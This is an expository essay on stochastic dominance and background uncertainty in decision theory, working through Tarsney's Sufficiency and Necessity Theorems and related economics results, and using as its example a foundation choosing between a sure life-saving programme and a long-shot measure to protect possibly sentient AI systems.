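# Stochastic Dominance, Background Uncertainty and Gambles on Digital Sentience

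## The choice between a sure good and a chance of helping sentient machines

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. One of its least disputed principles, stochastic dominance, applies when one option gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching every level of value. Few risky choices have that form, so the principle alone settles very little. Philosophers and economists have recently found that it settles much more for someone who is also very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, and that it can then require taking certain long shots. Digital sentience, the capacity of an AI system or other computer-based mind to have experiences that are good or bad for it, is a source of such long shots.

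Suppose a foundation can spend a fixed budget in one of two ways. It can fund a health programme that will certainly save one life, or it can fund a measure to protect AI systems, such as research into which of them can suffer, or changes in how developers train and run them. If the systems are sentient, they are moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, and the measure might spare a great many of them a great deal of suffering. If they are not sentient, the measure does no good.

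In a simple model of the choice, the sure thing, S, yields a modest value s for certain, and the long shot, L, yields a much larger value a with probability p and otherwise nothing. Both values are measured in life equivalents (LE), where one LE is the value of saving one typical happy human life, so the health programme has s = 1. The model leaves out measures that only partly succeed and measures that backfire. It also assumes that the welfare of machines and the welfare of people fit on one scale, which some people may well deny.

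Philosophers already discuss a similar choice. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either give it to a bednet charity, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, people could one day use positronium to run blissful human minds indefinitely. Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager. The doubt in this case is mostly about physics, but with present-day AI systems there are two sources of doubt, which it helps to distinguish.

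### Why a good chance of sentience can leave a tiny chance of success

The long shot pays off only if the systems are sentient and the measure makes the difference to them. Write q for the probability that the AI systems concerned are sentient, and d for the probability that the measure makes the difference if they are. Then

p = q × d.

Because d is already conditional on sentience, the multiplication does not require the two matters to be independent.

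The chance of preventing suffering depends on d as well as q, and d may be far smaller than q. Developers who would not otherwise have adopted the measure have to adopt it. It has to change what the systems undergo and not merely what they report. And one foundation's budget has to make the difference in a field where others are also spending money and making arguments. Someone who puts q at one in five takes digital sentience very seriously, but if d is one in a million, p is one in five million.

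Also, p cannot exceed d, because q cannot exceed 1. Even a complete proof that the systems are sentient would therefore raise p in this example only to one in a million. But if d is one in ten and q is one in five, p is one in fifty, which is not an outlandish bet. So AI welfare measures can be reasonable risks or wild ones. These figures are only illustrative, and estimating q and d for actual measures is harder.

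### Expected value and Pascal's wallet

An option's prospect lists its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The prospect of the sure thing, S, is s with probability 1. The prospect of the long shot, L, is a with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. This is s for S and p × a for L, so L has the higher expected value whenever a is greater than s/p.

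With p at one in five million and s at 1 LE, L has a higher expected value than S only if its prize is more than 5 million LE. A prize of that size is not absurd for software that its owners can copy at will. If a is 10 million LE, the expected value of L is 2 LE, twice that of S, and a foundation that maximizes expected value must fund the AI measure. The person whom the health programme would have saved will then die, and in 4,999,999 cases out of 5 million the AI measure will achieve nothing.

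Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, pushes this reasoning until it looks ridiculous. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for more money later. Pascal refuses. He allows perhaps one chance in a thousand that the man would come back with ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance that he would bring two thousand times as much, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, however many days he promises. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, and because he is committed to maximizing expected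 happy days, he hands over the wallet.

It matters that Pascal names his probability before he hears the size of the prize and does not lower it afterwards, though he did lower it when the offer was in money. One can sensibly reply that his credence ought to fall as the promise grows, but he keeps his wallet only if it falls at least as fast as the promise rises. The long shot raises the same difficulty. An advocate of the AI measure can increase a by supposing more systems, more intense experiences or a longer future, and each supposition lowers p. As long as a grows faster than p shrinks, the expected value rises, so the case for L looks stronger even as success becomes less likely.

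The mugger does not need magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour bases the mugger's script on research into existential risk and the long-term potential of humanity. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that people who want to do the most good with a career or a donation already face choices of this kind. If the future might hold 10^52 lives, expected value can favour trying to protect it even when the chance of having any effect is around 10^-30. A gamble is Pascalian when its expected value depends on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Tarsney does not think it irrational to take such a gamble, but he objects that expected value makes it compulsory, when it seems that a person may reasonably choose to do a substantial amount of good with near certainty instead.

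The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the general problem fanaticism. Under a fanatical decision rule, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure good. The full definition has a matching clause for very bad outcomes. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit, and it is hard to see why the value of saving lives should have one. Saving a third person does not seem to matter less because somebody has already saved two others.

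### Room for disagreement about risk

Tarsney considers two standard arguments that people must maximize expected value and finds both inadequate. One is that over an endless series of independent gambles, someone who always chooses the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly come out ahead. But nobody faces an endless series, and even a very long one would be of little use for L, since someone who took an independent one-in-five-million chance every day would wait, on average, more than 13,000 years for a success.

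The other defence starts from axioms of consistent preference. Anyone who obeys them behaves as if maximizing the probability-weighted average of some number, called utility, attached to each outcome. This is expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, even for someone who cares only about total welfare, utility could be any increasing function of that total, so it need not double when welfare doubles.

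The difference is large for the foundation. Suppose for now that its own project is the only thing of value. If the foundation's utility is the square root of value, S has a utility of 1 and L has an expected utility of about 0.0006. L would match S only if the prize were 25 trillion LE. If the foundation's utility has an upper bound, there may be no prize large enough. For example, the function x/(x + 1000) approaches 1 but never reaches it. S then has a utility of about 0.001, while L's expected utility stays below p, which is 0.0000002, however many machines it might save. With either utility function, the foundation satisfies the axioms and can turn down the AI measure without inconsistency.

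Some philosophers allow even more caution. Briggs (2015), reviewing Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, writes that Buchak rejects expected utility theory's claim that ideal rationality is risk-neutral. Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility theory multiplies by the probability itself. If the function is the square, a one-in-five-million chance gets a weight of one in 25 trillion. The long shot at 10 million LE is then worth 0.0000004 LE to an agent whose utility equals value.

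Expected value favours the AI measure by two to one, but three reasonable forms of caution favour the health programme by enormous margins. To persuade people who hold any of these cautious views, an argument for L would need to appeal to a principle they already accept, not to expected value alone.

### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Tarsney illustrates the definition with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Otherwise they pay nothing. The Tails ticket dominates because both tickets are certain to pay at least $0 and have a one-half chance of paying at least $1, but only the Tails ticket can pay $2.

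The Tails ticket does not win in every state of the world, though. If the coin lands heads, it pays nothing, while the Heads ticket pays a dollar. The argument for taking the Tails ticket anyway uses a third ticket, which pays $2 on heads and nothing on tails. This ticket is better than the Heads ticket if the coin lands heads and as good if it lands tails, so nobody has reason to prefer the Heads ticket to it. The third ticket also has the same prospect as the Tails ticket, a one-half chance of $2 and a one-half chance of nothing. If only the payoffs and their chances matter, anyone who should prefer the third ticket to the Heads ticket should also prefer the Tails ticket to the Heads ticket.

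The same procedure works in general. We divide the possible states of the world finely enough that they are all equally probable, then rank each option's payoffs from worst to best. If one option dominates, its tenth-worst payoff is at least as good as the other's tenth-worst, and the same holds at every rank. We can then rearrange the dominating option's payoffs among the states so that the two options' payoffs have the same rank in each state. The rearranged option is at least as good as the other in every state and better in some, and because the states are equally probable, each payoff keeps its original probability.

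The argument has two premises. The first, which few people would dispute, is that a person should not choose an option when another is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. The second is that it doesn't matter which states the good payoffs fall in. One might object that winning with a Heads ticket could feel different from winning with a Tails ticket. Tarsney answers that any such difference belongs in the value of the payoffs, and once it is included there, the Tails ticket may no longer dominate.

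A more serious dispute concerns outcomes that a person cannot rank. Suppose neither of two prizes is better than the other, nor are they equally good. A coin toss decides which prize goes into which of two boxes, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Dominance favours the left-hand box, since it gives the same chances of the same prizes plus a dollar. Yet whichever way the coin fell, the left-hand prize plus a dollar is still not better than the right-hand prize. Some philosophers conclude that either box is permissible. Ralf Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), and more recently Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, side with dominance. The dispute matters to anyone who thinks that machine welfare and human welfare have no exact exchange rate. It does not arise in the model of S and L, because both options are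 valued in LE.

### Who has to accept a dominance verdict

Expected utility theory fits dominance whatever the shape of the utility function, provided that more value always means more utility. To see why, write the possible levels of value in ascending order as x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with utilities u(x₀), u(x₁), u(x₂). An option's expected utility is then

u(x₀) + Pr(at least x₁) × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] + Pr(at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + …

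Every bracket is positive, because utility rises with value. The only other terms are the chances of reaching each level, and a dominating option's chances are at least as high at every level and higher at one or more. Its expected utility is therefore higher, whether u is a straight line, a square root or a curve that flattens out beneath a ceiling.

Buchak's agents, who maximize risk-weighted expected utility, also prefer the dominating option. Risk-weighted expected utility replaces each probability in the formula with a weighted version, and the dominating option still scores higher as long as the weight always rises with the probability. Easwaran has extended Buchak's approach so that it can incorporate even preferences based only on the worst possible outcome and still satisfy dominance.

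Dominance is therefore useful in an argument between people with different attitudes to risk. Showing that L has a higher expected value persuades only those who are neutral about risk. If L dominated S, the square-root foundation, the foundation with bounded utility and Buchak's agents would all have to choose L too, without changing their attitudes to risk. Dominance also never conflicts with expected value, since an option with a finite expected value can dominate another only if its expected value is higher.

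Two kinds of people can still decline the gamble. The first think we should ignore very small probabilities, a policy that can violate dominance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. A free ticket with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize dominates having no ticket, but someone who rounds that chance down to zero has no reason to take it. Few would be comfortable with that position. The second group has a stronger case, which depends on what counts as an outcome. The formula assigns utilities to outcomes, and an agent has to decide whether an outcome is the total value of the resulting world or only the difference she makes. If L dominates S as a gamble on how good the whole world will be, that verdict applies to agents who rank whole worlds. It may not hold for someone who cares only about the good her own budget does.

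### Neither option dominates on its own

Comparing S and L is now a matter of looking up, for each level of value, the chance of reaching it.

| Level of value | Chance of reaching it with S | Chance of reaching it with L |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to s | 1 | p |
| Above s, up to a | 0 | p |
| Above a | 0 | 0 |

In the running example, the sure thing, S, is certain to yield at least 1 LE, while the long shot, L, has a one in five million chance of doing so. But L has that same chance of yielding 10 million LE, and S has none, so neither option stochastically dominates the other. This would hold even if L offered a 99 per cent chance of a billion LE, because S would still be more likely to yield at least 1 LE.

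Tarsney gives a starker example, a choice between a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 0.51 chance of saving ten. Hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the first, but stochastic dominance does not require it, because the second has a slightly higher chance of saving at least one life. This suggests that the principle is plausible mainly because it requires so little, and a foundation could fund either the health programme or the AI measure without violating it. That conclusion assumes, however, that the foundation's project is the only value at stake. If an agent ranks whole worlds and has very little idea how much value the world already contains, S no longer guarantees that the total will reach any particular level.

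## How uncertainty about total welfare makes a gamble dominant

Someone who ranks whole worlds cares about the sum of two parts. Tarsney calls the part her own choice produces the simple payoff, and the part the world would contain regardless of her choice the background payoff. He gives the example of a young person choosing a fund for her retirement savings. Each fund's simple payoff is what the shares will be worth when she retires, but she cares about her total net worth, which also depends on everything else she will own by then.

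For the foundation, the background payoff is the value of all the lives that its grant does not affect, and background uncertainty is the foundation's uncertainty about that value. Tarsney assumes that the background payoff is independent of the agent's choice and of the simple payoff she gets from it, and that total value is the sum of the two payoffs. Background uncertainty still matters, even though any given background payoff adds the same amount to both options, because dominance compares the options' chances of reaching each level of total value, and background uncertainty changes those chances.

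### The Basic Gamble

Tarsney's simplest case is the Basic Gamble, an action that saves two lives with probability 0.5 and causes one death with probability 0.5. The alternative is to do nothing. He sets aside any special duty not to kill, so that only the number of lives matters. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 LE, but on its own it neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it, because it could yield either 2 LE or −1 LE, while doing nothing yields 0.

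Now suppose the agent is also unsure about the background payoff. We can describe her uncertainty by a density, β, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the background payoff lies in that interval. If she does nothing, β is her whole prospect. If she takes the gamble, we make two copies of β at half the height, one for each outcome. We slide one copy 2 units to the right, for the two lives saved, and the other 1 unit to the left, for the death. Adding the copies gives the density of the total:

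β_G(x) = 0.5 × β(x − 2) + 0.5 × β(x + 1).

To test for dominance, pick any level of total value x and ask how the gamble changes the chance of reaching it. The gamble lifts the total to x or above if the background payoff falls short of x by no more than 2 and the gamble succeeds. It drags the total below x if the background payoff is at x, or above it by less than 1, and the gamble fails. The two chances are

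- moved up: 0.5 × Pr
- moved down: 0.5 × Pr.

The gamble dominates if, for every x, it moves more probability up past x than down past x. Winning and losing are equally likely, so this holds when, at every x, the background distribution has more probability in the 2 units just below x than in the 1 unit just above it.

For a numerical example, suppose the background payoff follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a central peak and has tails that fall off exponentially. Its density is 1/(2ρ) × e^(−|x|/ρ), where the scale ρ measures its width. Tarsney sets ρ at about 166.9 LE, so that the agent is 95 per cent confident that the background payoff lies within 500 LE of the centre. We can set the centre at zero because moving the whole background left or right moves both prospects by the same amount.

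| Level x | Chance that the gamble lifts the total to x | Chance that the gamble drags the total below x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 LE | 0.0149% | 0.0075% | 1.98 |
| 0 | 0.298% | 0.149% | 1.99 |
| 500 LE | 0.0151% | 0.0075% | 2.02 |

The ratio is 1.98 at every level from −1 LE downwards and at least 1.98 at every level above that. The gamble is therefore more likely than doing nothing to reach any given level, so it dominates.

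### Why a factor of 2 over 3 units is enough

If the density were level, the wide strip would hold twice as much probability as the narrow one. In the right tail the density falls, which helps the gamble because the wide strip lies further left and is therefore taller as well as wider. In the left tail the density rises, so the narrow strip is taller. If the density rises steeply enough there, the narrow strip could hold more probability than the wide one, and the gamble would not be dominant.

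Together the two strips span 3 units. Suppose the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over any span of that length. Then even the lowest point of the wide strip is at least half as high as the highest point of the narrow one. The wide strip is also twice as wide, so it holds more probability. This is true wherever we place x, so the gamble dominates.

In the tails of a Laplace distribution, the density changes by a factor of e^(3/ρ) over 3 units. At Tarsney's scale this factor is 1.018, far below 2. It reaches 2 only when ρ falls to 4.3 LE, where the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the distribution, is 6 LE. The condition is also stricter than necessary. Comparing the strips directly shows that a Laplace background makes the Basic Gamble dominant once the background's IQR exceeds about 2.9 LE, slightly less than the distance between the gamble's best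 and worst outcomes.

Someone might refuse to risk causing one death unless she had an equal chance of saving five people. If the gamble's outcome is the only thing of value, she can decline the gamble without violating dominance. But if she ranks whole worlds, and her uncertainty about the rest of the world has this shape and is even a few lives wide, declining is a dominated option.

### The Sufficiency Theorem

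Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem extends this reasoning to any two options with finitely many possible payoffs. Call the options O and P, and for each level x let

Δ(x) = Pr(O yields at least x) − Pr(P yields at least x),

counting only simple payoffs. Where Δ is positive, O has the better chance of reaching x. The area under the positive part of Δ is the expected upside of choosing O over P, which we can write as U. The area of the negative part is the expected downside, D. The difference U − D is exactly the difference between the two expected values. For the Basic Gamble, Δ is −0.5 between −1 and 0 and +0.5 between 0 and 2, so D is 0.5, U is 1, and the difference is 0.5 LE, as it should be.

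Now let R be the largest ratio between the values of β at two points no further apart than the range of the simple payoffs, from the worst payoff in either option to the best. The theorem is:

If U / D > R, then O stochastically dominates P.

In words, O dominates whenever the ratio of expected upside to expected downside is greater than the largest proportional change in the background density across the range of payoffs. For the Basic Gamble, the ratio is 2 and the range is 3 units, which gives the condition we started with.

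For any level x, the choice between O and P can affect whether the total reaches x only if the background payoff falls within a particular window, which is as long as the range of payoffs. The upside raises the chance of reaching x by at least U times the lowest density in the window, and the downside lowers it by at most D times the highest density. Since the highest density is at most R times the lowest, the gain outweighs the loss if U is greater than R × D.

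We can now return to the health programme and the AI measure. Between 0 and s, the sure thing has the better chance of reaching each level, by 1 − p. Between s and a, the long shot does, by p. So choosing L over S has

D = (1 − p) × s and U = p × (a − s).

With p at one in five million, a at 10 million LE and s at 1 LE, D is almost exactly 1 LE, U is almost exactly 2 LE, and U/D is slightly above 2. The payoffs range over 10 million LE, so L dominates if the background density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over that distance. A Laplace background meets this condition if its IQR is at least 20 million LE.

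That is enormous compared with the value of saving one life, but it equals the value of saving only about 0.25 per cent of the people now alive. If the foundation ranks whole worlds and is at least this unsure how much value they contain, it has to fund the AI measure, even if it is cautious enough to have turned the measure down when considered on its own. Whether anyone's uncertainty has this width and shape depends on facts about the universe that the theorem does not establish. The theorem is also harder to apply to more Pascalian gambles, because a larger prize widens the range over which the density has to stay nearly level.

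### Stretching the background

R depends on how quickly the background density can rise or fall. Tarsney says a background has large tails if its proportional rate of change, |β′(x)| / β(x), never exceeds some finite limit r. In practice this means its tails fall off no faster than exponentially. For a Laplace distribution, r is 1/ρ. Under this limit, the density can change by at most a factor of e^(rℓ) over a distance ℓ, so R is finite for any two options with a finite range of payoffs.

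Suppose the agent becomes less certain, so that the distribution keeps its shape but becomes k times as wide. Every rise or fall in the density now takes k times the distance, so the limit on the rate of change becomes r/k, and R can be at most e^(rℓ/k). As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0 and R shrinks towards 1.

If O has the higher expected value, U is greater than D, so U / D is above 1. Even if it is only just above 1, stretching the background enough will bring R below U / D, and O will then dominate. The wider the background, the closer the ranking by dominance gets to the ranking by expected value.

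For a Laplace background whose IQR is m times the range of payoffs, R is the m-th root of 4. So R is 4 when the IQR equals the range, 2 when it is twice the range, and about 1.15 when it is ten times the range. In that last case, an option dominates whenever its expected upside is at least 15 per cent greater than its expected downside. For a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, Tarsney gives the corresponding figure as about 1.22.

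### How close dominance comes to expected value

Tarsney varies the Basic Gamble to see how much room for caution remains. The probability of causing one death is still 0.5, but the probability of saving two lives is p, and otherwise nothing happens. Expected value favours this gamble over doing nothing if p is above 0.25. With the Laplace background whose 95 per cent interval is ±500 LE, the gamble is dominant if p is above about 0.2523.

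The figure follows from the table above. In the left tail, the strip that can move up holds 1.98 times as much probability as the strip that can move down, so the gamble dominates if p × 1.98 is greater than 0.5. The Sufficiency Theorem alone guarantees dominance only when p is above about 0.2545. In the right tail the ratio is about 2.02, so doing nothing dominates the gamble if p is below about 0.2478. Attitudes to risk can now make a difference only when p lies between about 0.2478 and 0.2523. Before we added the background, an agent could decline the gamble even at p = 0.5, the highest value the gamble allows.

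Tarsney thinks that an interval of ±500 LE is implausibly narrow for someone who cares about the total value of the world, and he chose it to show how little uncertainty the result needs. He also tried a Cauchy background with the same 95 per cent interval, for which the gamble becomes dominant at about 0.2597. The heavier tails make dominance slightly harder, though one might have expected them to make it easier.

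The explanation is that the Cauchy distribution is steeper in the middle. It puts so much probability in its tails that its middle must be very narrow to keep 95 per cent of the distribution within 500 LE of the centre. Its IQR is about 79 LE, against 231 LE for the Laplace distribution, and its density changes by up to about 2.5 per cent per LE, against 0.6 per cent. Dominance has to hold at every level of value, so it depends on the steepest part of the distribution, wherever that is. Once the tails are no thinner than exponential, making them heavier does not help if the middle becomes steeper.

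Stochastic dominance agrees this closely with expected value because the payoffs are small relative to the spread of the background uncertainty. The agreement no longer holds when a gamble offers a tiny probability of thousands of lives.

### A theorem for any two gambles

Tarsney and three economists, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, each noticed that background uncertainty can create dominance. Tarsney gave a talk titled "Can First-Order Stochastic Dominance Constrain Risk Attitudes?" in June 2018. The following month, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz presented a more general theorem in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018). The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford published Tarsney's working paper in 2020. Tarsney and the economists describe each other's discoveries as independent, and as far as Tarsney knows, nobody had noted the possibility before, despite a very large literature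 on stochastic dominance.

The economists were thinking about money. A person deciding whether to buy a share or take a bet also faces risks to her job, her health and the price of her house. The economists asked whether such a risk, Z, can settle the choice between two gambles, X and Y. Their main theorem is as follows.

Let X and Y be gambles with finite expected values. If E[X] > E[Y], there is a random quantity Z, independent of X and Y, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z.

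The theorem places no other condition on X and Y, so their payoffs can be unlimited in size and their distributions can have any shape. Conversely, no independent Z can make X dominate Y unless X has the higher expected value. Once a Z makes X dominant, adding more independent noise preserves the dominance.

The idea behind the proof resembles the comparison of strips. For each level, take X's chance of reaching it minus Y's chance. These differences add up to E[X] − E[Y], which is positive, though individual differences may be negative. Adding noise replaces the difference at each level with a weighted average of the differences across levels. If the noise is spread out enough, this average is positive at levels near the centre, because the positive differences outweigh the negative ones. The hard part is making it positive at every level, however far out.

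Pomatto and colleagues solve this by building a suitable Z. They start with a normal distribution and add a random number of shocks. The probability of exactly n shocks is (1 − ε) × εⁿ, and ε can be as small as one likes if the normal distribution is wide enough, so there are usually no shocks. The result is almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution, but the rare shocks give it thicker tails.

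The background noise need not be enormous. For a bet that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues construct a background with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes the bet dominate doing nothing. About 99 per cent of the time, this background is drawn from a normal distribution. If the bet instead pays $100 or loses $50, a standard deviation of $4,551 is enough. They consider risks of this size realistic for people who might lose their jobs or whose houses might lose value.

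The theorem also yields an argument for expected value that does not require the agent to face any background uncertainty. Suppose someone puts a value C on every gamble (with a technical restriction to those whose moments, such as the variance, are all finite). She values a certain gain of 1 at 1, never values a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, and values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. Pomatto and colleagues prove that C must then be expected value. If E[X] > E[Y], we choose a Z that makes X + Z dominant, and

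C(X) + C(Z) = C(X + Z) ≥ C(Y + Z) = C(Y) + C(Z).

C(Z) appears on both sides, so X must be worth at least as much as Y, whether or not the person will ever face Z.

A cautious person can avoid the proof's conclusion by denying that the values of independent gambles add up. She might value one long shot at very little, and a thousand independent long shots at much more than a thousand times as much, because with a thousand she can expect some to succeed. This is reasonable, and it is much of what people mean by being cautious. So the proof shows that she has to give up that assumption, but it is unlikely to change her mind.

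### Why the background needs thick tails

The construction depends on the rare shocks. If the background value could not fall below some minimum, funding the health programme would guarantee a total of at least that minimum plus s. The AI measure would not guarantee this, so L could not dominate S.

A normal distribution has no floor, but it fails too. Pomatto and colleagues show why with a piece of algebra that we can adapt to S and L. Imagine an agent whose utility is −e^(−tx), where x is total value. The larger t is, the more she concentrates on avoiding the worst outcomes. Because an exponential of a sum is a product, her expected utility from L is

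−E[e^(−tL)] × E[e^(−tZ)],

and her expected utility from S is the same with s in place of L. The factor for the background appears in both and cancels out. What remains is a comparison between S and L alone, and if t is large enough she prefers S. Dominance would require every agent with a well-defined expected utility to prefer L. She has one, since E[e^(−tZ)] is finite for a normal distribution, and so L does not dominate.

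With a Laplace background, E[e^(−tZ)] is infinite once t reaches 1/ρ. The most cautious of these agents then have an expected utility of minus infinity whichever option they choose, so expected utility no longer gives them a reason to prefer S. This is part of the reason thick tails produce dominance. Some readers will feel that the argument gets this result by leaving out the agents who would otherwise have preferred S.

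Pomatto and colleagues respond that theorists commonly exclude such agents anyway. To avoid paradoxes involving infinite expected utility, theorists usually consider only utility functions that are bounded or grow no faster than some polynomial. Pomatto and colleagues add that any utility function can be replaced by one that agrees with it over as wide an interval as we like and is well behaved outside it, so we could not tell the two apart from observed choices. This is a good answer for an economist trying to predict behaviour, but a weaker one for a philosopher who wants to know whether extreme caution is irrational, because that question concerns the whole function, including the part that no one will ever observe.

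Dominance can fail when the background has thin tails. If we replace the Laplace background in Tarsney's example with a normal one that has the same 95 per cent interval, the Basic Gamble no longer dominates doing nothing. But it is less likely than doing nothing to reach a given level of total welfare only when that level is more than about 31,000 LE, or 120 standard deviations, below the centre. The probability of an outcome that far down has more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. An agent can therefore refuse the gamble without violating dominance, but only if she cares a great deal about outcomes that she is practically certain will not occur.

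### One background cannot serve every pair

By the theorem, for each pair of gambles with different expected values, some background makes the one with the higher expected value dominant, but no single background does this for every pair.

The order matters because an agent does not usually get to choose her background uncertainty. Pomatto and colleagues describe an exception. An auction designer who does not know how the bidders feel about risk can make honest bidding the best policy for all of them by adding a carefully chosen random amount to their payments. The foundation, however, has whatever uncertainty its evidence about the universe warrants. Some Z would make L dominant, but the foundation's own uncertainty may not be of that kind. Tarsney's theorem is more useful to the foundation because it can be used to test a particular pair of options against a given background.

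A single background can still work for many pairs of gambles. For any finite list of gambles with different expected values (and finite moments), Pomatto and colleagues rank the gambles by expected value, find noise that works for each neighbouring pair, and add these noises together. With the combined noise, each gamble dominates every gamble with a lower expected value. They also construct one background that works for every pair of gambles whose payoffs lie between −M and M and whose expected values differ by at least εM, where ε is fixed in advance. Its standard deviation is at most 30M/ε. For bets that pay between −$10 and $10 and whose expected values differ by at least $1, a standard deviation of $3,000 is enough.

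The background needed to cover so many pairs quickly becomes very wide. S and L have payoffs of up to 10 million LE and expected values 1 LE apart. To cover every pair of that kind, this recipe needs a background with a standard deviation of about 2.6 quadrillion LE, whereas the Laplace background that was just wide enough for S and L has a standard deviation of about 20 million. Another recipe could cover the same pairs with a narrower background, but no recipe could avoid a limit altogether. The required width grows indefinitely as the prizes grow and the differences in expected value shrink, but an agent's actual uncertainty does not grow with it. Whatever her background, some long shots will have a higher expected value than the sure thing but too small a chance of success for any prize to make them dominant.

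## The probability below which the gamble becomes optional

The probability below which the gamble becomes optional depends on the value of the sure thing and the width of the background uncertainty. Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem gives a condition that guarantees one option dominates another, but an option that fails the condition may still dominate. His Necessity Theorem gives a condition that every dominating option must meet.

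As before, Δ(x) is O's chance of yielding at least x minus P's chance, counting only simple payoffs. Write Δ⁻(x) for the size of Δ where it is negative, and 0 elsewhere. The theorem is:

If O stochastically dominates P, then max Δ(x) > max ∫ Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy, where each maximum is over all levels x.

Tarsney calls the integral the decrement. It is how much choosing O lowers the chance of a total of at least x, before counting anything O adds. The left side is the most that O can add to the chance of reaching any simple payoff.

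For the long shot and the sure thing, both sides are easy to work out. L's advantage over S is greatest for payoffs between s and a, where it equals p. Its disadvantage is 1 − p, for payoffs up to s. Write M for the largest probability that the background puts on any interval of length s. Then L can dominate S only if

p > (1 − p) × M.

Suppose the health programme saves ten lives, and pick any level of total value. If the background falls short of that level by ten lives or fewer, the health programme makes up the shortfall, but the AI measure does so only if it succeeds. Compared with the health programme, the risk that the AI measure fails therefore lowers the chance of reaching the level by 1 − p times the chance of such a shortfall. Success can raise the chance of reaching the level by at most p, because it happens only with probability p. If the reduction exceeds p at even one level,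 the AI measure does not stochastically dominate the health programme.

The prize a does not appear in the condition. Once the prize is large enough for a success to carry the total past a given level, making it larger does not raise the chance of reaching that level, whether the total ends up one life past it or 10^40.

Dominance can also disappear while the expected value stays fixed. Tarsney describes a "Pascalian transformation", which multiplies a payoff by some number c and divides its probability by c. If c is one million, a one-in-five chance of 100 LE becomes a one-in-5-million chance of 100 million LE, and both are worth 20 LE in expectation. As c grows, the left side of the theorem's inequality shrinks towards zero while the right side does not, so the inequality eventually fails. The requirement to choose the dominant option is therefore not fanatical. Given a sure good and a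 background, some probabilities are so low that no finite prize makes the long shot compulsory.

### Tarsney's rule of thumb

To use the theorem we need an estimate of M. Half of the background's probability lies in its interquartile interval. If s is tiny compared with the IQR, some stretch of length s within that interval must hold at least about its proportional share of the half, which is 0.5 × s/IQR. M also cannot exceed s times the peak of the density. For common distributions the peak is not far above the average density in the middle half: 1.39 times as high for a Laplace distribution and 1.27 times for a Cauchy. Tarsney rounds all this to

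threshold ≈ s / IQR,

which is right to within a factor of about 2 as long as the peak is no more than four times the average. In his example the sure thing is worth 10 LE and the background has an IQR of 10^9 LE. The threshold is then around 10^-8, or one in 100 million.

The rule can be rearranged to compare the IQR with s/p, the number of lives given up per unit of probability gained. Tarsney imagines a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and cutting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 10^-9, where avoiding the catastrophe might allow 10^52 future lives. Here s/p is 10^11, so the second option is likely to dominate if the IQR is well above 10^11 LE. If the second option cut the probability by only 10^-30, its expected gain would still be 10^22 lives, but the IQR would have to be around 10^32 LE for this option to be likely to dominate.

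In this form the rule does not depend on the size of the budget, at least where doubling the spending doubles both s and p. So a donor cannot avoid the requirement by splitting her money into gifts so small that each yields only a tiny probability, because each gift also gives up proportionately less.

A probability above the Necessity Theorem's floor does not ensure dominance. With a normal background, the floor is about as low as with a Laplace background of the same width, but L still never dominates because the normal distribution's tails are too thin.

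Tarsney's Pascalian version of the Basic Gamble causes one death with probability 0.5, saves 2,000 lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is higher than that of doing nothing if p is above 0.00025. With the Laplace background whose 95 per cent interval is ±500 LE, it stochastically dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.0030, which is twelve times as high. At that threshold, the gamble saves six lives and causes half a death in expectation. When the gamble could save only two lives, the two thresholds differed by less than one per cent.

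With a Cauchy background that has the same 95 per cent interval, the dominance threshold is about 0.0095, because the distribution is much narrower in the middle. Raising the prize from 2,000 lives to 2 million would lower the expected-value threshold to 0.00000025, but the dominance threshold with the Laplace background would stay at 0.0030.

### How this differs from ignoring small probabilities

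A fixed cut-off, below which people ignore a probability, would also stop an advocate from winning the argument by raising the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several objections to cut-offs, including that any particular figure looks arbitrary and that the simplest versions depend on how finely one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100 million, and a measure has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing about a billion machines from suffering. If we divide this chance into a thousand equally likely outcomes, each with a slightly different number of machines spared, every outcome has a probability of one in a billion. All of them fall below the cut-off, so we would ignore the whole chance.

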